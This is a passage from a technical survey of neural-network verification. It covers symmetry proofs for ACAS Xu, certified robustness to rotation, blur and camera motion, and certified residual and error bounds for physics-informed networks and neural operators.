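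In general, the verifier only has to cover a region that contains at least one version of every input. For an encounter, this is half the input domain, for example the half with the intruder on the left. For a list, it is the set of sorted lists, *x₁* ≤ *x₂* ≤ … ≤ *xₙ*, which can be described with *n* − 1 linear constraints. With ten items, the sorted lists fill less than a three-millionth of the original box. Verification time may fall by much less, because the number of cases the verifier has to split the problem into depends more on the network's ReLUs than on the volume of the input set. For a molecule, the verifier can place one atom at the origin, a second on an axis and a third in a fixed plane, which removes six coordinates.

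Optimisation researchers call this symmetry breaking. *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* (2023) applies it to graph neural networks, whose inputs are sets of connected nodes.

The property being proved must also be symmetric, meaning that an output is acceptable for *x* exactly when the transformed output is acceptable for *gx*. If the network is symmetric only to within ε, the proof on the smaller region needs a margin. Each score may be off by ε outside that region, so to show that one score always exceeds another, the verifier has to prove a lead of more than 2ε inside it.

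### What has been proved

There appears to be no published proof that an ordinarily trained network of practical size has a symmetry over its whole input domain. ACAS Xu is an obvious place to start, because its networks are small, verifiers have worked on them since 2017, and its score table has a natural symmetry that engineers have tried to use for compression. But Ladner and colleagues still use the original ten single-run properties in the main benchmark, none of which involves comparing an encounter with its mirror image.

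What does exist is a test. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, present a platform that passes one specification to several verification and testing tools. One of these, AIMOS, transforms test inputs and checks whether the network's answers change as expected. On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the share of matching answers was:

| Previous answer | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 89.7% |
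| Weak left | 95.9% |
| Weak right | 99.6% |
| Strong left | 95.3% |
| Strong right | 99.8% |

Girard-Satabin and colleagues conclude that the networks have a low but noticeable sensitivity to symmetry "on one input". But a true mirror image reverses two inputs and exchanges the left and right networks, so they may have tested something else. The differences between the weak-left and weak-right rows also suggest this. If "previous answer" means the previous advice, a full mirror test would compare the same pairs of runs in both rows, so the rows would agree whenever the test inputs were themselves symmetric. The table therefore can't show how symmetric the networks are.

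*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a similar proof attempt, which used a later version of the platform to compare the outputs of two networks. Every verifier ran out of time. The 2026 competition results are more encouraging: α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems that compared two ACAS Xu networks. This doesn't guarantee success on a mirror query over the whole input domain, but the format and tools for trying one now exist.

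*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) offers an even smaller target, a simplified system with the same five kinds of advice and mirrored turn rates. Its networks have three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 units each. A mirror query would therefore have 250 ReLUs across the two runs, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network has, and only three inputs to split.

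### What has been measured

Researchers have measured learned symmetry far more often than they have tried to prove it. Gruver and colleagues calculated the Lie derivative for 410 image classifiers and averaged its squared size over test pictures. More accurate models were generally more symmetric under small shifts, rotations and shears. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks were no more symmetric than vision transformers, even though only the convolutional networks are designed to respond consistently to shifts, by applying the same filters across the whole picture.

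Much of the error came from aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid turns into false coarse patterns. ReLUs and similar functions create such detail inside the network. The Lie derivative detects this error, but a test that shifts images only by whole pixels misses it.

Gruver and colleagues also found that the models were less symmetric on test pictures than on training pictures, and even less so on medical images unlike anything in their training data. This may be a problem for global proofs, which must cover many inputs far from the training data. *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types* (2024) likewise measures symmetry from gradients instead of sampled transformations, but it still relies on a sample of inputs.

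In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a network's prediction error on molecules comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotate a molecule at random, run the network and rotate the prediction back. A perfectly equivariant network would give the same result every time. When the loss is the average squared error, it is exactly the sum of the error of the average prediction and the variance of the predictions around that average, which is the part due to imperfect symmetry.

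In a network that predicts forces on atoms, the spread fell to 0.1% of the loss on held-out data within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In a model that generates protein structures, it was still about 6% after a million steps at the worst noise level tested. Shen and colleagues conclude that rotational symmetry is easier to learn than the main task. These percentages refer to squared errors, so 0.1% of the loss corresponds to a symmetry error about 3% as large as the total error, and 6% corresponds to a symmetry error about 24% as large.

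Domina and colleagues compared the errors without squaring them, using PET, a transformer network for simulating atoms that has no built-in rotational symmetry. For each test structure, they averaged over a grid of orientations and divided the symmetry error by the total error. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, with forces and stress predicted directly rather than derived from the energy. A small symmetry error means little by itself, as their training curves show. Early in training, the stress predictions were almost perfectly symmetric because they were close to zero, and the symmetry error rose as the predictions became useful.

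Some recent models have learned much less symmetry. *EquiVLA* (2026) tests GR00T N1.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, by rotating the overhead image and the position of the robot's hand in steps of 45 degrees. Over 500 observations, GR00T N1.5 had an average symmetry error of 7.754, compared with 0.284 for a version modified to respect rotation. The modified version's remaining error comes mainly from its image-processing network, which still divides each image into a fixed grid.

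## Invariance to rotation, lighting and viewpoint around given images

Researchers cannot prove that a classifier ignores rotation in every possible picture, but they have proved many weaker statements about single pictures. A typical statement is that a classifier's label for a given photograph stays the same when the photograph is rotated by up to 10 degrees. The specification has the same form as local robustness, but its input set consists of transformed versions of the picture instead of a box around it.

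### One parameter, many pixels

Rotating an image slightly can change individual pixels completely. Rotating a 28-pixel-wide image of a handwritten digit by 6 degrees moves a stroke that lies 10 pixels from the centre by about one pixel, so pixels at the stroke's edge can go from black to white.

A row of three pixels with values 0, 1, 0 shows the problem. Suppose the bright dot moves right by *t*, where *t* is between 0 and 1. It now lies between two pixels, so the software has to interpolate, dividing the light between them in proportion. The row becomes

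0, 1 − *t*, *t*.

A local robustness box around the original row needs ε = 1 to include the shift by a full pixel, and that box contains every possible row. A separate range for each pixel is tighter because it fixes the first pixel at 0, but it still lets the other two vary independently between 0 and 1. Their sum can then be anything from 0 to 2, although it is exactly 1 in every shifted row.

Suppose a network detects the dot by adding up the pixels and subtracting ½, with a positive result meaning "dot present". The result is ½ for every shift. Over the box it can fall to −½, so the verifier would report a completely black row as a counterexample. To avoid this, the verifier has to treat *t* as the input and track how each pixel depends on it.

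### Placing the transformation in front of the network

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) does this with Semantify-NN, a tool that adds the transformation to the network as extra layers. For the row, a single layer computes 0, 1 − *t* and *t*. The original picture becomes part of that layer's weights and constants, so the combined network's only input is *t*. Linear bound propagation then substitutes back to *t* and finds (1 − *t*) + *t* − ½ = ½, which proves the property.

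Changes in brightness and contrast need one extra layer of ReLUs. If a pixel has the value *x*, a contrast change *c* and a brightness change *b* turn it into (1 + *c*)*x* + *b*, cut off at 0 and 1. This equals

ReLU((1 + *c*)*x* + *b*) − ReLU((1 + *c*)*x* + *b* − 1).

A change of hue can also be expressed exactly as a layer of ReLUs. On one CIFAR-10 network, Mohapatra and colleagues proved robustness to hue changes of 1.7 degrees on the colour wheel, on average, when they bounded each pixel separately. Adding the hue layer raised this to 21 degrees, and also splitting the range of hues into parts raised it to 58 degrees. The smallest hue change at which a grid search found an error was 87 degrees on average.

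As with the pendulum, a grid search can't replace the proof, because it can miss violations between grid points. Shifts by whole pixels are an exception, because there are finitely many and a program can try them all.

Rotation is much harder to express in layers. Each pixel of the original contributes to a given pixel of the rotated picture only over a narrow range of angles, so its contribution is zero except for a short spike. Straight-line bounds around such a spike enclose a lot of empty space. Without splitting, Semantify-NN could prove robustness to rotations of up to 0.6 degrees on average for one MNIST network and 0.008 degrees for one CIFAR-10 network.

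### Splitting the range

Even perfect bounds on each pixel would not let a verifier handle a wide range of rotation, lighting or viewpoint in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass of linear bound propagation verifies a set of pictures, it also verifies every average of those pictures.

For example, shifting the row 0, 1, 0, 0 by two pixels gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The average of these two rows is 0, ½, 0, ½, which has two faint dots. A network that counts dots should answer "two" for this average, so no single pass can prove that it answers "one" for every shift of up to two pixels, even if it does. Splitting the range at *t* = 1 solves this problem because within each half, the average of two shifted rows is itself a shifted row.

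Splitting requires one verification run per piece, and Mohapatra and colleagues found that rotation could need around 40,000 pieces. They reduced the number of runs with what they call implicit splitting. The verifier computes the range of each unit's input separately for every small piece, merges these ranges, and builds one set of linear bounds for all the pieces. The merged ranges are narrower than ranges computed over the whole interval at once. The final version cut the angles into intervals of half a degree, each with 100 implicit pieces.

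| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit pieces | Full splitting | Grid search finds error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.627° | 2.515° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.041° | 0.206° | 31.53° | 33.43° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.042° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

These are averages over 200 test images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong class. Ruling out all wrong classes at once would give smaller angles.

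### Fitting lines to each pixel

Semantify-NN bounds each step of the rotation separately, and the errors accumulate. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) instead treat the whole computation from the angle to a pixel's final value as one function. Their system, DeepG, finds a line below this function and a line above it.

To rotate a picture, software takes each pixel of the new picture, calculates where it came from in the old one, and averages the four nearest old pixels, giving closer ones more weight. This is bilinear interpolation. The resulting pixel value is a complicated function of the angle, but easy to compute for any one angle, so DeepG starts by sampling. In Balunovic and colleagues' worked example, one pixel of a handwritten digit has these values (angles in radians):

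| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

DeepG then uses a linear program to find the line that stays below all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. The result is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line isn't yet a valid lower bound, because DeepG has checked it only at five angles. At φ = 0, for example, it equals 1.07, which is brighter than any pixel can be.

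DeepG next computes an upper bound on the gap by which the line rises above the true curve between 0 and π/4. It starts by bounding how fast this gap can change. If the rate never exceeds *L*, then on an interval of width *w* the gap is at most its value at the midpoint plus *Lw*/2. DeepG repeatedly splits the interval with the highest bound until the overall bound is within a chosen tolerance of the true maximum gap. In the example, it finds a gap of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10, which gives the sound bound 0.97 − 0.90φ.

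DeepG finds a line above the pixel's values in the same way, then finds both lines for every other pixel. It passes the lines to an ordinary verifier. Since all the lines depend on the same φ, the verifier accounts for the pixels changing together, as they did in the row.

On MNIST networks, DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees either way for 87.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77.0% and 0%. Balunovic and colleagues also tried linear bounds for each step separately, which proved robustness to shifts of a quarter of a pixel for 14% of images. DeepG, which bounds the whole chain of steps at once, proved it for 90%.

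Combined transformations were harder to verify. When images could be scaled by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees and changed slightly in brightness and contrast, DeepG proved robustness in only 34% of cases. The true share of robust cases may be much higher, since 100 random transformations of each image had caused no errors.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses bounds made of several line segments. This helps with the pixel in the example, which stays nearly constant at first and then falls steeply. By DeepG's rule, the best single upper line for the samples, before any correction, is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which is far too high at large angles. At φ = 0.7 it gives 0.85, while the pixel's value is 0.44. Adding a second, steeper upper line, such as 1.44 − 1.3φ, lowers the limit there to 0.53. However,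 the extra segments make the input set more complicated, and the paper's verifier uses mixed-integer programming, which is slow on large networks.

### Where rotation proofs stand in 2026

Researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have since made DeepG much faster. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, which computes the same kind of lines without a solver. They prove that the best line always touches at least one sample, so the program can use a simple formula to find the best slope for a line through each sample, then keep the best line. It also replaces the repeated splitting with a fixed grid of small intervals. A GPU can do both calculations for all pixels at once.

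The table compares the two programs on the first 100 test images of each collection. The percentages are calculated over all these images, including those the network misclassifies before any transformation.

| Images and transformation | Correct without transformation | Proved by both | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
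| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 99% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG can't use a GPU. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than its developers had reported.

The speed matters mainly because it allows finer splitting. With intervals of 6 degrees, Super-DeepG proved 86% of the MNIST rotations, below the 91% that Batten and colleagues' method had reached in 28.3 seconds per image. With intervals of 1 degree, Super-DeepG proved 98%, which is every image the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the proof rate has barely changed since 2019. Cohen and colleagues' 65% of all images is 88% of the correctly classified ones, and Balunovic and colleagues had reported 87.8% for the same range of angles.

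A faster tool called FGV uses simple interval bounds and compensates with extremely fine splitting. It works well on networks trained for it, proving MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees for 94.2% of 10,000 test images in two milliseconds each. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, which had no such training, it stopped improving at 23%. Making the intervals ten times smaller again, down to two millionths of a degree, proved no more cases.

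Robustness is still difficult to prove for larger images. TinyImageNet contains images 64 pixels wide in 200 classes. For a TinyImageNet network from the annual competition, Super-DeepG proved robustness to rotations of up to 5 degrees on 18% of images, taking 3.73 seconds per image. FGV reached 10% before it ran out of memory.

Each additional parameter in a transformation also multiplies the work. The shifts in the table have a horizontal and a vertical parameter, each split into 10 intervals, which makes 100 pieces per image. Six parameters split the same way would make a million. Cohen and colleagues want to verify a system that finds runways in pictures taken during landing, but their tool handles only classification so far. Locating an object is a different task because the correct position moves with the picture.

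### Blur and camera shake

Blurring is easier to verify than rotation because every pixel depends linearly on the strength of the blur. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the table of weights is called a kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use a strength *z* that runs from 0, which leaves the picture unchanged, to 1, which applies the full kernel. For a kernel that averages three neighbouring pixels, the row 0, 1, 0 becomes

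*z*/3, 1 − 2*z*/3, *z*/3.

This is exact and needs no sampling or correction. One linear layer in front of the network can compute it. Motion blur works the same way, with the weights arranged along a line in the direction of the shake. Since the combined network has one input, the verifier can keep splitting the range of *z*.

Brückner and Lomuscio tested ResNet18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures that it classified correctly. The table shows for how many pictures they proved that the classification stays correct at every strength of blurring or sharpening from 0 to 1. For each of the others, the verifier found a blurred or sharpened version that the network misclassified.

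| Kernel width in pixels | Box blur | Sharpening | Motion blur, 90° | Motion blur, 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 35 |
| 5 | 22 | 43 | 34 | 23 |
| 7 | 14 | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| 9 | 10 | 40 | 17 | 21 |

No query ran out of time, although the network is large for verification. Across all their networks, Brückner and Lomuscio found that kernel width and permitted strength mattered much more than network size. Many of the failures at a width of 9 are understandable, since a CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide and a full blur destroys much of its content.

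An earlier method covered all kernels of a given width at once by letting each pixel vary between the darkest and brightest of its neighbours. This again gives a box, and when Brückner and Lomuscio tried the method on the same networks, it proved nothing, even at a width of 3. But their own method needs a separate query for each kernel, so proofs for shake at 90 and 135 degrees don't cover 110 degrees. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VeriDou, a tool that covers a continuous range of kernels and adds independent noise in each pixel.

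Real optical blur may not fit a simple kernel. *veriFIRE* (2026) describes an industrial wildfire detector whose manufacturer models blur with a function too complicated for current verifiers. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the function and placed it in front of the detector. Its four inputs are two for the target's position, one for its brightness and one for a blur parameter that varies in manufacturing. The researchers consider the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. The proof covers the imitation, however, so its relevance to the real camera depends on that judgement.

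### Why digital rotation is not a true symmetry

Transformations in a symmetry group can be undone and combined without loss. This is true of rotating a real object, but generally not of rotating a digital image.

Interpolation is one cause. Shifting the row 0, 1, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, ½, ½. Shifting the result back by half a pixel averages neighbouring values again and gives ¼, ½, ¼, so the single bright pixel is blurred. Two rotations of 5 degrees likewise produce a different picture from one rotation of 10 degrees.

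The edges of the picture cause further losses. If the dot in the row moves right by two pixels, it leaves the frame and no shift can bring it back. Turning a square picture by 45 degrees pushes about 17% of its area out of the frame and leaves empty corners that the software has to fill. Quarter turns of a square picture avoid both problems because they only rearrange pixels.

Proofs for small rotations therefore can't be chained into a proof for large ones, as they could for reordering a list. Each proof also depends on how the software computes the rotated picture. Semantify-NN weights old pixels by their straight-line distance and fills the corners by extending the edges of the picture, whereas DeepG uses bilinear interpolation. A network may pass with one rule and fail with the other. Neither rule exactly reproduces what a turned camera records, because the camera takes a new picture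 that includes parts of the scene outside the old frame.

Full rotation invariance would not always be desirable either, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. This is another reason these specifications limit the angle.

### Guarantees from random sampling

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's layers. *TSS* (2020) adapts it to transformations such as blur and rotation. It builds a new classifier that returns the class the original network is most likely to give when the image is transformed with a randomly drawn parameter.

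Take changes in brightness, ignoring the cut-off at black and white, and draw the random change from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most likely class has probability *p_A* and no other class has a probability above *p_B*. If someone brightens the picture by α beforehand, this only moves the centre of the distribution by α. The old and new distributions overlap heavily when α is small, so the probabilities can't change much. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer as long as

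|α| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*)),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normally distributed number falls with probability *p*. For *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the limit is 1.28σ. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network.

Nobody knows *p_A* exactly, so the program has to estimate it by running the network many times. If 1,000 random versions of a picture all get the same class, then *p_A* is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. This gives a limit of about 2.5σ, and a hundred times as many samples raises it only to 3.8σ.

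With smoothing, up to one certificate in a thousand could be wrong at this confidence level, whereas a deterministic proof involves no chance if the verifier is sound. The certificate also does not apply to the original network. Anyone who relies on it has to use the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs for every picture and can only estimate which class is most likely. Cohen and colleagues left smoothing out of their comparison because they require deterministic guarantees.

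The calculation also relies on two successive brightness changes being equivalent to a single one. Rotations of digital images lack this property, so *TSS* needs a separate variant for rotations that accounts for interpolation errors.

### Moving the camera

When a camera moves, near objects shift more than distant ones and may reveal things behind them, so no formula can compute the new view from the old picture alone. The MetaRoom benchmark in the annual competition therefore uses three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes, stored as dense clouds of coloured points. A program projects the points onto pictures of 32 by 56 pixels, and a convolutional network with four or six layers assigns each picture to one of 20 classes. The camera either moves along one axis or turns about another.

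The benchmark's makers calculated the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the permitted camera motion and wrote only these ranges into the specification, so the tools don't receive the camera's position. As with the three-pixel row, the ranges form a box that doesn't capture how a single number, the camera's position, determines the whole image.

Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright, each solved 99 of the 100 problems in 2026, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The proofs cover more than camera motion, because the boxes contain many pictures that no camera position would produce. The 6 counterexamples may be such pictures, so they don't show that a real movement would make the network fail. If the makers missed a position where some pixel leaves its range, the proof doesn't cover that position, and the verifier can't detect the omission.

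The benchmark's success rate is high because the motions it covers are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give example ranges of 0.00001 metres for movement and 0.00025 degrees for turning, in either direction. That movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, and vibration alone would move most cameras further.

Covering useful distances would take many such boxes. One centimetre of travel needs 500 and one degree of turn needs 2,000, so covering every combination of the two would take a million boxes for a single starting view. Wider boxes would reduce the number, but each would contain more impossible pictures and be harder to verify.

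## Networks that must satisfy a differential equation

Suppose a metal rod starts out hot in the middle while ice keeps both ends cold. The temperature *u(t, x)* at time *t* and position *x* obeys the heat equation,

*u_t* = κ*u_xx*,

where *u_t* is the rate of change over time, *u_xx* is the second derivative with respect to position, and κ depends on the metal. Engineers usually solve such equations on a grid, one small time step after another. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes the two numbers *t* and *x* and directly returns an estimate of the temperature.

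Training a PINN requires no solved examples. A program picks sample points, computes the network's derivatives there with the chain rule, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared residual. For the heat equation, the residual is

*r(t, x)* = *u_t* − κ*u_xx*,

where *u* now stands for the network's output. The program also penalises errors in the starting temperature and at the ends of the rod.

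Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) are attractive because they are fast once trained. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an equation for contaminants spreading through groundwater. A conventional solver takes about a minute per point, while a trained PINN takes less than three milliseconds.

A natural specification is that the equation's residual stays below some tolerance at every time and position. The input set is a box with only two dimensions, so verifying the whole domain may be feasible, whereas it is infeasible for images. Verification is still difficult because the condition contains derivatives of the network.

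### What sampled residuals miss

A function can have a residual of zero at every sample point and still be wrong almost everywhere. Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, show this with the equation *u(x)* = 0 for *x* between 0 and 1. Their function is 0 at evenly spaced sample points and rises steeply to 1 between them. Adding more sample points doesn't help if the function also becomes steeper. The same construction works for a differential equation if this function is the residual.

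Trained networks show milder versions of the problem. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a small PINN had a root-mean-square residual of about 0.019 at its 50 training points. Bounding the residual on each of 10,000 short intervals gave a guaranteed upper bound of 0.077 over the whole domain. The residual rose steeply towards both ends of the domain.

Eiras and colleagues' groundwater network is a more serious case. The largest residual in 10,000 random samples was 0.033, which looks acceptable, but a million samples included one of 4.6.

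### Bounding derivatives layer by layer

∂-CROWN, a verifier by Eiras and colleagues, extends CROWN's linear bounds to derivatives. It works on networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. A ReLU network would be a poor choice for the heat equation because the network's second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

A network with a single unit, *u(x)* = tanh(2*x*) for *x* between 0 and ½, illustrates the steps. The verifier first computes ordinary bounds. The unit's input *y* = 2*x* lies in [0, 1], so *u* lies in [0, 0.762].

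The chain rule gives the first derivative, *u_x* = 2 tanh′(*y*). The slope tanh′ falls from 1 to 0.42 as *y* goes from 0 to 1, so *u_x* lies in [0.84, 2]. In a deeper network, each layer multiplies the derivatives from the previous layer by its weights and by the slopes of its units. ∂-CROWN encloses each slope between two straight lines, as CROWN does for the unit itself.

Differentiating again gives *u_xx* = 4 tanh″(*y*), which lies in [−3.08, 0]. In a deeper network, the second derivative of a unit's output has two terms,

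tanh″(*y*)·(*y_x*)² + tanh′(*y*)·*y_xx*,

where *y_x* and *y_xx* are the derivatives of the unit's input. The verifier already has bounds on *y_x* from the previous step and on *y_xx* from the previous layer.

The residual may also multiply these quantities together. Burgers' equation,

*u_t* + *uu_x* − ν*u_xx* = 0,

is a simple model of a fluid moving along a line, where ν is the viscosity. In the example, the separate ranges of *u* and *u_x* allow a product of up to 0.762 × 2 = 1.52. The true maximum is 0.77, because *u* is largest where its slope is smallest. ∂-CROWN bounds the product with McCormick envelopes, which Qin and colleagues also used, and then substitutes the linear bounds on *u* and *u_x*. With tangents at the middle of the range as upper lines, this lowers the limit to 1.17.

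Splitting the domain tightens the bounds further. With ten equal pieces, even plain intervals give a limit of 0.86 in the example. ∂-CROWN samples the residual to estimate its true range, then repeatedly splits the piece whose bounds extend furthest beyond that range.

The tool saves time by reusing the bounds CROWN has already computed for each unit's input instead of tracing every derivative back through the whole network. In 10,000 seconds on Burgers' equation, it computed an upper bound of 3.6 on the residual, compared with 13 for a version with full backward tracing and 53 for plain intervals.

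### What ∂-CROWN proved

Eiras and colleagues tested four PINNs, all from earlier publications or trained with published methods. The equations were Burgers' equation, the groundwater equation (known as diffusion-sorption), a nonlinear Schrödinger equation from quantum physics, and the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how the components of an alloy separate. They report squared residuals, and the table shows the square roots of those values.

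| Equation | Hidden layers × units | Largest residual in a million samples | Certified limit | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.134 | 0.321 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 14 days |
| Allen-Cahn | 6 × 40 | 3.28 | 3.29 | 8 days |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 4.59 | 4.62 | 28 days |

The limits hold at every point of each domain and are close to the sampled maxima, especially for the last two equations. For those two, the proof mainly confirms that the residual is large somewhere but not much larger than sampling had found. Checking the initial and boundary conditions took at most 40 minutes each. Even though the largest network has only about 41,000 parameters, checking the residuals took days on a laptop because ∂-CROWN split each domain two million times.

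A network with a large residual can still be accurate. The Allen-Cahn network's residual exceeds 3 somewhere, but its average error against a numerical solver was about 0.008. For Burgers' equation, Eiras and colleagues compared networks from different stages of training and found that the largest residual and the largest error tended to fall together. That comparison used sampled points, and ∂-CROWN itself gives no guarantee about the error.

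### From residual to solution error

A limit on the error requires a stability result, a theorem about the equation that says how strongly it can amplify a residual. Take

*u′* = *u*, with *u*(0) = 1,

whose solution is *eᵗ*. Suppose a network *v* starts at exactly 1 and a verifier has proved that its residual *r* = *v′* − *v* is never larger than 0.01 in size. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the error *d* = *v* − *u* satisfies

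*d′* = *d* + *r*, with *d*(0) = 0.

The residual keeps adding error, and the equation makes the existing error grow. The worst case is a constant residual of 0.01, so the error at time *T* is at most

0.01(*e*ᵀ − 1).

This bound is 0.017 at *T* = 1 and about 1.47 at *T* = 5. It is the tightest possible, because the function 1.01*eᵗ* − 0.01 has a residual of 0.01 and exactly this error. The solution reaches 148 at *T* = 5, so the error there is only about 1% of it.

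With *u′* = −*u*, existing errors fade instead, and the same residual allows an error of at most 0.01(1 − *e*⁻ᵀ), which never reaches 0.01. More generally, if *u′* = *F(u)* and *F* changes by at most *L* times the change in *u*, a residual of ε allows an error of at most ε(*e*ᴸᵀ − 1)/*L*. *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates* (2024) describes exponential bounds of this kind as well known. Both equations have *L* = 1, so this bound is 1.47 at *T* = 5 for both, and a useful estimate has to take the particular equation into account.

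Poisson's equation, −*u″* = *a*, is an easy case. It gives, for example, the shape of a stretched string under a load *a*. If a network has the right values at the ends of an interval of length 1, its error *d* is zero at both ends and satisfies −*d″* = *r*, where *r* is the residual. A constant residual produces the error *rx*(1 − *x*)/2, which peaks at *r*/8. The error is therefore at most an eighth of the largest residual.

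Mukherjee and colleagues combined estimates like this with certified residuals for several equations:

| Equation | Certified residual | Guaranteed limit on error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.032 | 0.0040 | 0.0018 |
| Wave | 0.00007 | 0.00047 | 0.00025 |
| Allen-Cahn | 0.0007 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Linear elasticity | 0.0007 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The limits are at most about twice the measured errors, except for Poisson's equation, where the ratio is 2.2. They also include certified errors in the initial and boundary values, which are much larger than the residual in the last two rows. This Allen-Cahn problem has a hundred times more diffusion than Eiras and colleagues' version, which makes its solution much smoother.

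The error bounds were looser for the van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with adjustable stiffness. The guaranteed maximum error was 0.017 at the lowest stiffness and 0.23 at the highest, where the measured error was still only 0.0012.

For the heat and wave equations, *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) derives explicit constants that multiply the square root of the integral of the squared residual over the domain, instead of the maximum residual. The heat equation's constant does not depend on how long the simulation runs, because heat flow smooths errors away. The wave equation's constant grows roughly in proportion to the running time. To bound the integral over the whole domain, the algorithm evaluates the residual at the centre of each small cell and bounds how much it can vary within the cell.

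Other estimates cover simpler equations. *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) covers most linear ordinary differential equations, which involve a single variable such as time. It also covers some nonlinear ordinary equations and first-order linear equations in several variables. *Exact and approximate error bounds for physics-informed neural networks* (2024) extends the approach to nonlinear first-order ordinary equations, but outside one special case its bound is only approximate, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error.

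*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids stability constants by training two extra networks to enclose the solution. For *u′* = *u*, any function *w* with *w*(0) ≥ 1 and *w′* ≥ *w* stays above the true solution, and reversing both inequalities gives a function that stays below it. The verifier only has to check these inequalities over the whole time interval. It uses interval arithmetic that rounds outwards, so the proof also covers rounding errors. The exponential growth remains, because once there is a gap between *w* and the solution, the inequality forces the gap to grow at least as fast as *eᵗ*.

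### Resonance, chaos and shocks

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, tried the same two steps on neural operators, networks that take a whole function, such as the load on a string, and return a solution. For each equation they fixed one input function:

| Equation | Certified residual | Guaranteed limit on error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
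| Poisson, one dimension | 0.111 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.94 | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Helmholtz | 0.283 | 18.0 | 0.0007 |
| Burgers | 0.270 | 1.02 | 0.0024 |

The figures for Burgers' equation are root-mean-square values over the domain, and the others are maxima. The residual bounds are tight in every row, so the loose limits in the last three rows come from large residuals or from the stability estimates.

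Resonance can make the residual of the Helmholtz equation, −*u″* − κ²*u* = *a*, small even when the network's error is large. If the error is a wave of frequency ω, the residual is (ω² − κ²) times the error, and this factor is close to zero when ω is close to κ. A theorem that bounds the error using only the size of the residual has to allow for such waves, even if the network's actual error contains none.

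In chaotic systems, the problem gets worse over time. If small differences between two states double every second, an error can grow a millionfold in 20 seconds. For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, Hsiang and colleagues found the stability bounds too loose to be useful and certified only the residual. They fed a network's output back in as its input for 25 steps of 0.1 time units each. The certified residual stayed below 10 for eight steps, then rose to around 100,000 as sharp features appeared. The upper and lower bounds stayed close together, so the rise is a real failure of the network, not an effect of loose bounds.

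Shocks create a different difficulty because the solution's derivatives don't exist there. In Burgers' equation without viscosity, *u_t* + *uu_x* = 0, fast fluid catches up with slow fluid and the solution develops a jump. A step from 1 down to 0 satisfies the equation on both sides of the jump however fast the jump moves, but only a speed of ½ conserves momentum. A residual check that skips the jump would therefore accept a shock moving at the wrong speed.

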